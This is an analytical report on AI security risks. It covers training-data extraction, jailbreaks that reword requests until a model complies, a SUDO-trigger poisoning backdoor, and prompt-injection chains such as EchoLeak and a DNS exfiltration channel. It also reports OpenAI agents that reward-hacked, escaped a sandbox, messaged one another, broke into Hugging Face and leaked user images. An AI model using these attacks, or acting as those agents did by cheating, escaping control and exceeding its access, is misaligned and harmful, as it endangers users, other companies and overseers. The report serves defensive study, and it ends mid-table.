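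The lead matters much more if the closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but models were expected to become so, possibly soon. Encryption may be an early case. In December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat, though not an immediate or widespread one, to some of the encryption that protects banks and governments. If a closed model can repeat those discoveries and open models can't, a spy agency that stole it might be able to read messages before their owners had switched to stronger encryption. ProtoThema points out that intelligence agencies may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A few months' lead could be enough for them.

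The damage also depends on what the thief does with the weights. A state would probably keep them secret so that only it gained the advantage. If someone posts them online, as happened with LLaMA, anyone can get them and no one can take them back.

Distillation complicates the objection, because some of the companies accused of it publish their models' weights. If their progress really depends on training on answers from Claude and GPT, open models are close behind closed ones partly because of distillation. Better protection for the closed models' weights wouldn't prevent this, so it would mainly protect the abilities that distillation transfers poorly, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

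### Is the theft of weights a platform failure?

The other objection is that closed weights sit on the provider's servers, so anyone who steals them has breached the platform. RAND's list of 38 attacks supports this. Only five are specific to AI, and two of those are distillation and extraction through the model's answers. The rest, such as stolen passwords, bribed employees and tampered software updates, would work against any company with a valuable secret. Anthropic's list of likely routes to theft includes attacks on its cloud systems and on the interfaces it uses to host models. Anthropic also requires other companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, because a thief needs only one copy.

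The objection is right about the cause, but weights exist before a service has any customers. They are stored on the computers used to train and test them, and a spy could steal an unreleased model from there without accessing any chat history or customer's key. A developer that closed its public service would still have to guard the weights.

Gathering millions of people's conversations in one place creates a target that wouldn't otherwise exist, but model weights are a target wherever they are, and keeping fewer copies leaves fewer places to attack. RAND therefore advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks happened after copies had spread.

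Even if the theft is a platform failure, the risk also depends on the model's abilities. The chance of a theft depends mostly on the platform's defences and on who wants to get past them, while the damage depends mostly on the model. Stealing a model that is no better than one available as a free download costs its developer some money but puts others in little danger. As models become more capable, the risk grows even if the defences stay the same, because a theft could do more damage. The chance of a theft probably grows too, because more capable models attract more capable thieves.

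## What harm can a model do with no customer data or tools attached?

A model can also cause harm when its weights remain secure. Suppose the furniture importer uses a model that only receives and returns text, with no mailbox, stored chats or tools. Its answers may still contain passages memorised from the training data or follow a pattern that a stranger planted there. They may also cause harm when somebody acts on them.

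### How training text comes back out

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token of the training text more probable. This mostly teaches the model general patterns of language, but if a passage appears many times in the training data, the model may memorise it. Given the opening words, the model then assigns a very high probability to each correct next token and reproduces the passage.

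The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it will produce all 50 about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9^50 is about 0.5%. That is far higher than for ordinary text, where many different words could come next at every step. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore count a 50-token passage as memorised if its probability is at least 0.1% (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). They checked this threshold on books published after the models' training, and apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, nothing in those books came near it.

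Chatbots are harder to test for memorised training data because developers train them further to answer questions instead of continuing a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way round this in the version of ChatGPT then in use. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After several hundred repetitions it sometimes produced other text, a small part of which matched the training data word for word. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages this way for $200. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information and confirmed that 16.9% contained memorised details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

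Nasr and colleagues confirmed these details by finding them in nine terabytes of public web text, so everything they counted was already online. They could not have confirmed a leak from a private document this way. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before publishing.

### Whole books

Later researchers turned to books, partly because of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

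Most models had memorised very little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of pirated books, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A low average can therefore hide the fact that a model has memorised almost all of one book. Researchers got the model to write out nearly the whole novel, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D".

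Commercial services add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether these safeguards stop people from extracting books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each of four models the start of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they randomly altered the spelling and word order of the request until the model complied. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words as extracted.

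| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it produced. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

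Fine-tuning, the extra training that customers can buy, weakens the refusals further. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. In one experiment, models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced parts of books by more than 30 other authors when given only summaries. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect. Training on machine-written stories had little effect, so the fine-tuning probably restored access to text the models had already memorised.

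Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, counting every matching run of five or more words across 100 attempts per excerpt. Short runs are weak evidence of copying, and in the experiments on unfamiliar authors, runs of fewer than ten words made up about three-quarters of the matched text, while runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%. In control tests, however, chance matches were well below these results. The models also clearly memorised long passages of some books. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

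Few people would pay $120 and send hundreds of requests for an imperfect copy of a novel. The harm falls mainly on copyright holders and on the developers they sue, since American courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work. For customers, the danger is in fine-tuning a model on their own files. Popular books appear many times in the training data, so these experiments can't show how often a model would reproduce a contract that appears only once. But a company that trains a model on confidential documents should assume that anyone allowed to use the model may be able to extract parts of them.

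### Keys in the training data

Public training data also contains working credentials. Truffle Security, which makes a program for finding exposed secrets, scanned the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 11,908 working keys and passwords in 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages, as Leon (2025) reports in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*. About 63% of them appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

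The title claims more than the scan established. DeepSeek released V3 in the same month as the archive, so it is unlikely to have trained V3 on that copy, though earlier archives probably contained similar secrets. Truffle Security also counted the keys in the data and did not extract any from a model. A model may well be able to reproduce the most common keys, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. But a thief has little reason to get them from a model, because a scanner can find them on public web pages and check that they work.

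A memorised key is harmless once its owner cancels it. Leon says the companies that had issued the most exposed keys cancelled several thousand after Truffle Security contacted them. A memorised medical detail or home address can't be cancelled in the same way.

### Planting behaviour through training data

Developers collect training text from websites that almost anyone can write, so an attacker can try to poison a model by putting text there for it to learn from. The attacker may want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't include the trigger.

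Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so an attacker would need to control more documents for a larger model. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the later experiment.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the runs covered all four sizes and used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The other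 36 runs covered only the two smaller sizes, with half or twice as much text per parameter. The team ran each combination three times.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

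The team then gave the models 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the resulting text was. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may explain why the extra clean text did not stop the backdoor from working.

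Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic says the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder behaviours such as writing vulnerable code. Leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

There is some evidence of worse behaviour, but it comes from fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. An attacker would find fine-tuning data harder to poison than web pages, because developers choose it more carefully.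 But contractors write some of it, and one of them could be working for the attacker.

The experiment also stopped before the safety training that a commercial model goes through, so it doesn't show that a backdoor planted in web text would survive that training and reach users. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the team continued training the model on clean text.

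Unlike the team, a real attacker also has to get pages collected and kept for training, and can't be sure of either. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The result means that large training sets can't be relied on to dilute poison until it stops working, but it doesn't show that anyone could poison a leading model today.

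### Answers that do damage when somebody uses them

A model's answers can cause harm even if nobody attacks the model. Truffle Security began its scan after noticing that several models advised programmers to write API keys directly into their code, where visitors to the finished website may be able to read them. Models learn from bad examples as well as good ones, and they can pick up this practice even from code whose keys have expired.

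For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that could each be solved securely or insecurely. The models wrote insecure code in 45% of cases. They usually avoided SQL injection, the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli, but failed 86% of the tests for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

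Veracode chose tasks in which a mistake was possible, so 45% is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. Veracode also didn't test human programmers on the same tasks, so its results can't show that models are worse than people. Newer models may do better, as OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about 70% of the tests when Veracode repeated them in October 2025. Still, one mistake can be expensive. The stranger who used about $600,000 worth of METR's model credits got in because AI-written code had silently turned off a login check.

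Models also recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name from public registries. If a model keeps inventing the same name, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code. The next programmer who follows the model's advice will install the attacker's package instead of getting an error message.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. When the team ran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times each, 43% of the names appeared every time. This repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because only a name that many people will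 receive is worth registering.

These rates come from models that companies have since replaced, and a coding service can check package names against the registry before showing an answer. But this check only confirms that a package exists, not that it is safe, so an invented name will pass once an attacker has registered it.

Other users want harmful answers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The developer offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic, this person could not have written the encryption, or the parts that hide the program from security software, without Claude's help. Anthropic closed the account.

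Claude needed no access to any victim's computer to give this help. How much damage followed is unclear, and buyers could already get ransomware from other sellers. The case suggests that a model can enable someone to sell ransomware they lack the skills to write themselves. It also shows an advantage of hosting, since Anthropic would have had no account to close if the seller had run an open or stolen model on their own hardware.

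### Repairing a flaw that every copy shares

A flaw in the weights is present wherever the model runs. One badly configured database exposes one company's customers, but a backdoor in a popular model would give an attacker who knew the trigger the same opening in every product built on it. Losses from a model flaw can therefore be correlated across companies, even if each has its own account, server and security team.

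Buying models from several developers may not help much, because they train on similar data. Liu and colleagues found that the amounts their three models reproduced from each book had correlations of 0.90 or higher (1 is a perfect match), and that the models had largely memorised the same passages. Poisoned web pages could also end up in several companies' training sets.

The losses may be spread over time. An attacker can use one trigger everywhere at once, but insecure code leaves different security holes in different programs, and someone has to find each one. Invented package names fall between these two cases because one malicious package can affect every programmer who receives the same bad advice, but only when each of them installs it.

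A provider can fix a hosted model for every customer by replacing it on its own servers, and it can add a filter within hours while it works on a better model. Only customers whose software depends on a particular version need to do anything.

A provider with this power may not use it quickly or well. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their method on 9 September 2025, and three months later it still worked on some of the systems. Google's filter had at first cut off the copied text from Gemini, but the team got past it partly by asking the model to continue "without citation metadata".

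Such repairs often leave the flaw in the weights. Liu and colleagues compared the versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta published before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version reproduced much of the tested books, while the later one reproduced almost nothing until fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of the text back. Reliably removing a memorised book or a backdoor may require training a new model without the data that caused it, which is slow and expensive.

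When the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively put the total since its release at one million. If nine in ten of those downloads were replaced with a corrected version, 100,000 would remain. A court could order Meta to stop distributing the model, but there would be no practical way to find every copy.

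People who run their own copies of a model can inspect the weights and retrain it themselves, while customers of a hosted service have to wait for the provider to do it. But few have the skill or money to do this, and copies that nobody maintains will keep their flaws. An attacker who discovers a trigger years after the developer has fixed it could still use it on those copies.

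## When an assistant with access leaks data or breaks in, which layer failed?

Most assistants can do more than return text. If a model can search a mailbox or send a message, an attacker who gets instructions into its prompt may be able to steal data. The theft works only if the model follows those instructions and the platform has given it access to the data.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

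The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's e-mail as one sequence of tokens. A service can label the e-mail as untrusted, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model likely to follow them, but nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli. In both, a computer carries out instructions that an attacker supplied as data. But programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command.

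*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that LLMs don't separate instructions from data and that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently confusable". He therefore advises companies to limit the damage an LLM can do, and says that if they can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM.

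### Three conditions for a theft

A model that follows an attacker's instructions doesn't necessarily leak anything. Willison lists three conditions that together make data theft easy: the assistant can read private data, it processes text that an attacker controls, and it can send information out.

The furniture importer's assistant meets all three conditions when it reads a swindler's quote. If it had no access to the mailbox, the hidden instructions could spoil its answer, but the assistant couldn't collect the other suppliers' prices. If it read only documents written inside the company, the swindler couldn't reach it. If it couldn't send anything out, it might collect the prices, but the swindler would never receive them.

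Vendors can easily overlook a way for data to leave the system, such as loading an image from an address that contains the stolen data. Willison lists 14 products in which researchers found this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data took. The models could still follow hostile text, but attackers could no longer use that route to steal data.

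Such a barrier can have gaps. Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make Claude put private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that in July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul used a website with a link for each letter, and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

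Data theft requires all three conditions, but sabotage requires only two, because an assistant that can delete files or change an order can do damage without sending the attacker anything.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal from those files by sending an employee one e-mail. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question later that made it retrieve the e-mail. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which got past one safeguard after another:

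1. Copilot's search put the stranger's e-mail into the same prompt as the company's internal documents.
2. A classifier checked the e-mail for injected instructions, but let it through because it read like an ordinary business request to the employee.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address in its answer.
4. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise the format of this one.
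5. The employee's app automatically loaded the image that the address pointed to.
6. The app accepted images only from approved addresses. One of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from any other address, so Microsoft's own server passed the details to the attacker.

Only one of these six steps happened in the model. The theft would have failed if the model had ignored the e-mail, but also if the link filter had been stricter, the app hadn't loaded images, or the Teams service had refused unknown addresses. Each safeguard worked for the cases its designers had expected, but together they let the data out because the app trusted the Teams service, which would fetch from any address.

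Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral describe changes only to the software around the model. For example, Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside e-mail in some situations. Excluding outside e-mail makes Copilot safer but less useful to a company whose suppliers e-mail it.

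Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which somebody used prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. That is hard to accept because Willison's list begins two years earlier, and EchoLeak, like the cases on that list, was a demonstration by researchers.

### The leak in ChatGPT's code environment

ChatGPT can run code in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet connection. But the sandbox could still look up the numerical addresses of websites, and these lookups pass through outside servers. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how an attacker could hide data in the names being looked up.

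The hostile instructions could come from a "productivity" prompt the user copied from a website, or from a custom version of ChatGPT the attacker built. The researchers built a "personal doctor" and gave it laboratory results with a patient's name on them. Their server received the name and the medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user it had not sent the file anywhere.

Check Point Research explains that ChatGPT did not treat the lookups as a data transfer because it worked on the assumption that the sandbox couldn't send data. The platform is more to blame here than in EchoLeak. Training a model to ask before it sends data out helps little if the model has wrong information about which actions send data.

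OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. According to Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security*, there is no sign that criminals used it. The article presents Check Point's view and recommends that company's products.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Nobody is known to have lost data through EchoLeak or the ChatGPT flaw. Many of the attacks that researchers show at conferences also have no known victims. At Black Hat in August 2025, researchers from the security company Zenity got a customer-service agent to e-mail them records from a customer database. According to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025), the agent was a copy modelled on one that McKinsey used, so McKinsey lost nothing.

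*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found hostile instructions on public web pages. Their presence shows that somebody is attempting attacks, but not that an assistant has obeyed. Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to such an attack. A thief did get METR's API key from an agent, but by asking for it directly.

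Known thefts by prompt injection look small compared with the theft of Drift's tokens, which exposed hundreds of companies, but some may have gone unnoticed. The EchoLeak e-mail included an instruction that Copilot not mention the e-mail, and the leak would have looked like a broken image to the employee.

### Four configurations

It helps to vary the model and its access separately. If the importer's employee asks an assistant about a quote that contains hidden instructions, a weak model often follows them, while a resistant one rarely does.

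| | Without connectors | With connectors to mail and files, and a way to send data out |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | The comparison of suppliers may be false. The swindler may also get the current conversation if the service has an overlooked way out. | The swindler can get other suppliers' prices and anything else the assistant can read, and may be able to send messages in the company's name. |
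| **Resistant model** | An injection usually achieves nothing. A break-in at the provider would still expose stored conversations. | An injection usually achieves nothing, but one that works costs as much as with the weak model. A thief with the access token can still read the mailbox. |

The best argument for blaming the platform is that removing connectors reduces how much can be lost, while a better model makes a loss less likely. The platform determined what the assistant could read and where it could send data. Engineers can check those settings in advance, but they can't check how a model will respond to every possible sentence. Rich Harang of Nvidia told the Black Hat audience to design systems on the assumption that the model is vulnerable.

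The argument for blaming the model is that the access was legitimate. An employee who wants an assistant to compare quotes has to let it read them. If a supplier's letter included an order to send a copy of the other suppliers' prices, a human assistant with the same permissions would see that the supplier had no authority to give it. Ordinary software with the same permissions wouldn't follow the order either. The model therefore adds a risk that the mailbox connector alone doesn't pose.

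Both accounts are correct about the cause, but they lead to different fixes. Removing access works immediately but takes away part of what the customer is paying for. Improving the model keeps the assistant useful if the improvement is reliable enough.

### Can developers make a model resistant?

Recent results are much better than the NCSC's warning might suggest. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of prompt injection against Claude Code, its programming assistant. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had hired, wrote 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic couldn't see in advance. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models ran in "auto mode", which decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user, so the result measures this control together with the models.

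The true success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, a rate as high as 0.4% would still produce this result about one time in 20. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 different attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also study failures and change the wording, which might raise the rate.

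Willison would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop the assistant from following a project's instructions to run a harmless-looking package that steals files once it starts. In a separate test that Anthropic reported, auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while human testers refused only 13.6%. That is a strong reason not to rely on people clicking "approve", though auto mode would still have let 11% through.

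David C's position is that no amount of training gives a guarantee. That doesn't depend on current failure rates, and a test can't disprove it. For a company choosing an assistant, however, a model that fails one time in 1,000 is much better than one that fails one time in ten, particularly if few people have a reason to attack it.

### Designs that limit the harm

The NCSC article recommends safeguards that don't depend on an LLM's judgement. For example, it endorses the rule that a model reading text from someone should have no more permissions than that person. Under this rule, the importer's assistant couldn't open the company's files while reading a stranger's e-mail.

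OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT. A prompt injection can still affect an answer, but it has far fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at higher risk and made ChatGPT less useful. Willison likes the design but infers from it that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

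CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to keep the connectors and make them safe. It divides the work between two models. If the importer's employee asks for a chart of this month's quotes, the process runs as follows:

1. A planning model sees the employee's request but none of the quotes. It writes a short program that fetches the quotes, extracts the prices and draws the chart.
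2. A second model reads the quotes and returns the prices. It has no tools, so it can't send a message even if a quote tells it to.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce rules, such as never sending prices from the mailbox to an outside address.

The swindler can still make the second model return a false price. But the swindler's text never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step that leaks the other suppliers' prices.

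This protection prevents some legitimate work. If the employee writes, "Do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks," the planning model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read the e-mail. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports results on AgentDojo, a set of tests for assistants with tools. The system completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, or about one in 12 fewer.

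The protection can also fail when one assistant passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this text as data, but the agent in charge then included it in a request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

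The team's remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On its extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new version. The new version also completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the most capable models. Most attacks failed even without CaMeL, so they may be weaker than those a determined attacker would try. The team also turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so the figures measure only how well it protects the plan.

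Controls outside the model evidently vary widely in how well they work, since those tested in *INFUSE* brought no clear benefit. CaMeL's advantage is probably that the model choosing the actions never reads the hostile text.

### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe and that the danger comes from text written by someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies without any outsider telling them to.

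OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its systems, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

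OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to behaviour that training had probably encouraged. The agents cheated by looking for solutions instead of working them out, a habit known as reward hacking, because training rewards a high score even when the model gets it in an unintended way. They also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer the test required but kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the scoring program would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

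The agents also needed access, and they got it through a package store that OpenAI ran so that they could install software. The store was connected to the internet. Many agents shared one login to the store and left one another messages there, although most were supposed to work alone. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The credentials led them to further flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

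OpenAI had chances to intervene. An alert on 27 June led its staff to the agents' activity in the package store, but they decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The June alert fell outside the period covered by a separate 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

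CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as of security. That seems fair, because the breach required both agents that cheated and a sandbox they could escape. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public services would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the same model would have been less dangerous on a better-guarded platform, but nobody has tested this claim on the incident itself.

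In EchoLeak, Microsoft had given Copilot permission to read the files it leaked, so an engineer could have listed in advance what could leak. By contrast, OpenAI had given its agents permission to install software, and they used it to take control of another company's servers. A list of permissions is therefore a poor guide to what a highly capable model can reach, because the model may find flaws that neither the platform nor its suppliers know about. The main victim was also a company that had not connected anything to these agents.

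### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links weren't publicly listed, but anyone who had one could presumably open it. OpenAI got the sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to get the rest removed, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026).

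The agents had the images because OpenAI uses some consumers' data to train its models. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that consumers have to opt out to prevent this, while OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data. OpenAI wouldn't say when the agents had posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. It was still searching its logs, so the number may rise.

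As far as is known, nobody told the agents to publish anything, so their conduct was one cause. The other was OpenAI's decision to keep users' images and make them available to agents that could reach the internet. Users who had opted out in time would have been safe whatever the agents did.

OpenAI had removed names and other identifying details before using the images. It said it could therefore no longer connect the images to the people who had supplied them, so it could not tell the affected users what had happened.

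## What do incident counts, vulnerability records and cost surveys show?

A case such as the 53 leaked images can show how a platform and a model fail together, but not how often either one fails. Several organisations have tried to count. IBM and the American telecoms company Verizon publish the best-known yearly reports on data breaches, and other groups record software flaws, security tests and attacks on AI.

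### IBM's survey of breached companies

Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews staff at organisations for IBM's report on the cost of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach of an AI model or application (IBM, 2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) puts the share at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

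Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so these percentages don't apply to all companies. The counts are also fairly small. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organisations is 78, and 21% of 602 is about 126. Ponemon recruits a different group each year, and part of the rise may reflect wider use of AI.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
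| Reported a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of these, lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% | 92% |
| Most common type of AI incident | Compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins (30%) | Compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins, and wrong cloud settings (27% each) |
| Reported an incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval | 20% | 43% |

These access controls include limits on what each employee may open and a second factor at login. They belong to the platform layer, so the 92% seems to support blaming the platform, though companies without an AI breach may lack these controls too. Only 40% of all organisations in the 2026 study applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, nearly half of the organisations without an AI breach had such controls, compared with 8% of those with one. The difference is large, but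 people whose AI system has just been breached are more likely to judge their controls inadequate.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems and not from flaws in a particular model. The two most common types of incident support this. However, the most expensive type was model inversion, an attack on the model itself that reconstructs training data from its answers. It cost $6.07 million on average, compared with $5.89 million for prompt injection, $5.25 million for wrong cloud settings, and $4.37 million for compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins. Emerging Europe warns against concluding that attacks on models always cost more than platform failures, since some other attacks on models cost less than wrong cloud settings.

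The total cost of each type of incident depends on how common it is as well as its average cost. Model inversion made up 24% of AI incidents in the 2025 edition. If its share was the same in 2026, model inversion cost these companies slightly more in total than wrong cloud settings did. This comparison is rough because one breach can involve both.

Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells tools for managing logins, encryption and security. A company can buy these tools to protect its platform, but it can't buy a fix for a model another developer made, so IBM's preferred explanation also suits its business.

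IBM separately counts breaches in which criminals used AI as a tool, for example to imitate someone's voice. These are often confused with attacks on AI systems. They made up one in four malicious breaches in 2026 and cost about $6 million on average. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6 million as the average for all breaches, but the correct figure is $4.99 million.

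### One set of answers, sorted in two ways

The 2025 edition breaks down the AI incidents by type of attack. Organisations could choose more than one type, so the shares add up to 107%. The table below sorts the types first by which layer contained the flaw and then by which layer held the attacker's target.

| Type of attack | Share of organisations with an AI incident | Approximate number | Layer with the flaw | Layer with the asset |
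|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise (apps, APIs, plug-ins) | 30% | 23 | Platform | Platform |
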